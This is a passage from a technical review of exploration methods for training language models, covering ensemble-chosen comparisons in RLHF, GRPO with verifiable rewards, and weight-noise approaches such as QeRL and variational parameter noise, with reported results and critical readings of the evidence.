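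Two other ways of estimating uncertainty beat the greedy agent on all four data sets: an epinet, and a method that fits a normal distribution to the last layer's weights, much as NeuralLinear does. The second method had the lowest regret throughout.

### Ensembles that choose which answers to compare

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then use the reward model to improve the answers. They usually show people whichever two answers the language model generates, even if the reward model can already predict which one people will prefer.

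An ensemble of entire language models takes a lot of computation, although *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes one that draws a single member per prompt to write both answers. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept a single language model, Google's Gemini Nano, and added an ensemble of ten small reward networks that use its internal features.

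For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers. The agent drew one reward network and picked the answer that network scored highest. It then drew again until a network scored a different answer highest, and submitted the two answers for comparison. This procedure is called double Thompson sampling. The networks score complete answers, so the draws affect which answers people see but not how Gemini Nano writes them.

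A simulator based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on real human preferences replaced the raters. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons as the usual practice, which took 30,000 to reach the same quality. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best method tested that used a single reward network.

The gain probably came from choosing better comparisons, since the ensemble predicted individual preferences no more accurately than a single network. How the agent used the ensemble also mattered. An alternative called infomax, which picks the pair whose outcome the reward networks disagree about most, did well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used comparisons on answers that were clearly not the best.

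Dwaracherla and colleagues did not retrain the language model. Their finished system picked the best of 100 answers from Gemini Nano, so it could only give answers that Gemini Nano would write. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed this limit by updating a language model with 9 billion parameters after every batch of 64 comparisons. They also enlarged the ensemble to 100 members with random prior networks, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

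The new system generates 16 answers per prompt and selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble. This is the infomax rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the system selected a positive and a neutral answer rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

Asghari and colleagues' system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. This tenfold saving combines the effects of exploration and continuous updating, because the system kept learning from its own latest answers, while ordinary RLHF collected all its answers from the original language model. A third version also updated continuously but chose pairs of answers at random, and it too did much better than ordinary RLHF. Only the gap between the two continuously updated versions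 can be credited to exploration. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

These figures come from simulated raters, and the same simulator supplied the training feedback and scored the results. Real raters might prefer different answers, or be less consistent in ways that make informative comparisons harder to find.

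### What changes when the model can already solve some problems

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer automatically. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks instead of human preferences. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

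Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

An untrained agent on Deep Sea almost never finds the reward, but a pretrained language model usually solves some problems from the start. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35% on six mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. Exploration remains difficult on problems the model rarely solves. If its chance of a correct answer is 1%, a group of 16 sampled answers includes at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, only about one group in 600 does. As a result, reinforcement learning can make the model more reliable on problems it already solves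 without teaching it to solve new ones.

Language models normally explore by sampling each token from a probability distribution. Raising the temperature flattens this distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more common without changing how the tokens rank. Sampling draws new randomness for every token, as in per-state exploration. It is more useful than random moves on a chain because each token depends on the earlier ones, so one unusual early choice can change the rest of an answer. But high temperatures introduce errors throughout a long solution. Adding noise to the weights can change which token ranks first, and the model can keep the same noise for the whole answer.

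### Rounding errors as weight noise

*QeRL* (2025) studies the weight noise caused by quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16. The rounding errors slightly change the network and flatten the model's token probabilities, which *QeRL* interprets as a form of exploration.

The rounding errors stay the same throughout training, so *QeRL* adds random noise that shrinks as training proceeds. The paper describes drawing new noise for each forward pass through the network, which during generation would mean a new draw for every token. The table gives percentage scores after reinforcement learning. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the BigMath scores are averages over four benchmarks. All versions train only a small set of added weights.

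| Model and training data | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GSM8K | 76.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 88.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, BigMath | 35.7 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 14 billion parameters, BigMath | 40.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| 32 billion parameters, BigMath | 42.2 | 41.4 | 45.6 |

The 4-bit model with added noise beat the 16-bit model in every row, but the evidence that exploration caused this is weak. The added noise lowered the score in one row, and rounding alone lowered it in another. Two other 4-bit formats also introduce rounding errors, so they should have benefited too if rounding noise were useful in itself, but on GSM8K they scored no higher than the 16-bit model at either size. The practical advantages are clearer. *QeRL* cut the stored weights of the 7-billion-parameter model from 15.2 to 5.9 gigabytes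 and made training 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

### One noise draw for a whole answer

*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* applies the method of Plappert and colleagues more directly, with the noisy copy writing complete answers for the clean model to learn from. GRPO assumes that the model learns from its own answers, so the method multiplies each token's contribution to training by

w = min( clean model's probability / noisy model's probability, C )

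The constant C stops a few tokens from dominating the update. This correction raised the average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, from 74.3% to 76.9%.

The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where pass@256 was 81.6% with weight noise and 72.7% with the best temperature setting in training. The paper attributes the gain to consistency over long answers, which averaged 1,978 tokens on this test. But the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than three problems. On the three other benchmarks in the comparison, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points.

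Weight noise can also make single answers less reliable. In a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average chance that one answer is correct from 33.8% to 31.9%, while pass@256 rose only from 72.0% to 72.5%. Scaling the noise by its effect on behaviour, as Plappert and colleagues did, worked less well than fixed noise. That rule uses one batch of problems to set the noise for the next, which may be much easier or harder. A rule that instead used the model's confidence and the similarity of its answers on the current batch raised average pass@256 to 79.5%, compared with 74.7% for ordinary GRPO.

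The trained model also solved some AIME problems that the original model had failed in all 300 attempts, often using approaches that did not appear in those attempts. This is consistent with the trained model having discovered new solutions but does not prove it, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem would still fail 300 times in a row about 74% of the time. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning might also have solved some of these problems.

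### Learned noise and several draws per problem

Noise of equal size on every weight ignores how much each weight matters. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, instead learned a separate noise level for each weight:

σ = 1 / √( λ(h + δ) )

Here h estimates how sharply the training loss curves as the weight changes, so weights that strongly affect the loss get less noise. δ is a small constant, and λ stands for the amount of data. With their starting value of h = 0.001 and λ = 10⁹, σ is about 0.001. But they tune λ by hand, so the noise does not shrink simply because the model has seen more problems.

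The three versions tested all keep one draw for a whole answer. B3PO uses a single draw for all answers in a training step. M3PO makes four draws and scores the four answers from each draw as a separate group. C3PO also makes four draws but scores all 16 answers together, so answers from different draws are compared with each other. The table shows the average percentage of correct single answers on six mathematics benchmarks.

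| Training | Olmo 3, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.0 | 32.7 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| Best of three methods that alter token choices | 42.4 | 45.8 |
| B3PO | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| M3PO | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| C3PO | 44.0 | 46.9 |

C3PO outperformed GRPO in all three repeated runs on Olmo, though by a small average of 0.89 points. On programming problems, C3PO scored 15.2% and GRPO 13.8%. The versions with several draws needed about as much computation as GRPO but took about 1.5 times as long, because current software is inefficient at generating text from several sets of weights.

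Venkatkrishna and colleagues also measured exploration directly by counting how often each method found a correct answer to a training problem when GRPO found none, and the reverse. M3PO and C3PO gained more problems than they lost throughout training, whereas the methods that altered token choices did not. These counts are better evidence of exploration than the final scores, because all three versions also use a different optimiser from GRPO. C3PO shares its optimiser with B3PO, so its higher scores suggest that comparing answers from different draws helps.

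Replacing the learned noise levels with a single level of similar size lowered C3PO's average on Olmo to 42.1%, below GRPO's. Keeping one noise draw for a whole answer was therefore not enough to improve single answers, which is consistent with the losses from equal-sized noise in the 4-billion-parameter model. This test used only one seed.

The version closest to pure Thompson sampling drew new weights for every answer and then always chose the most likely token. Its reward oscillated wildly during training, and even its most stable run did markedly worse than C3PO, which keeps the same noise for a whole answer and adds fresh randomness at every token.
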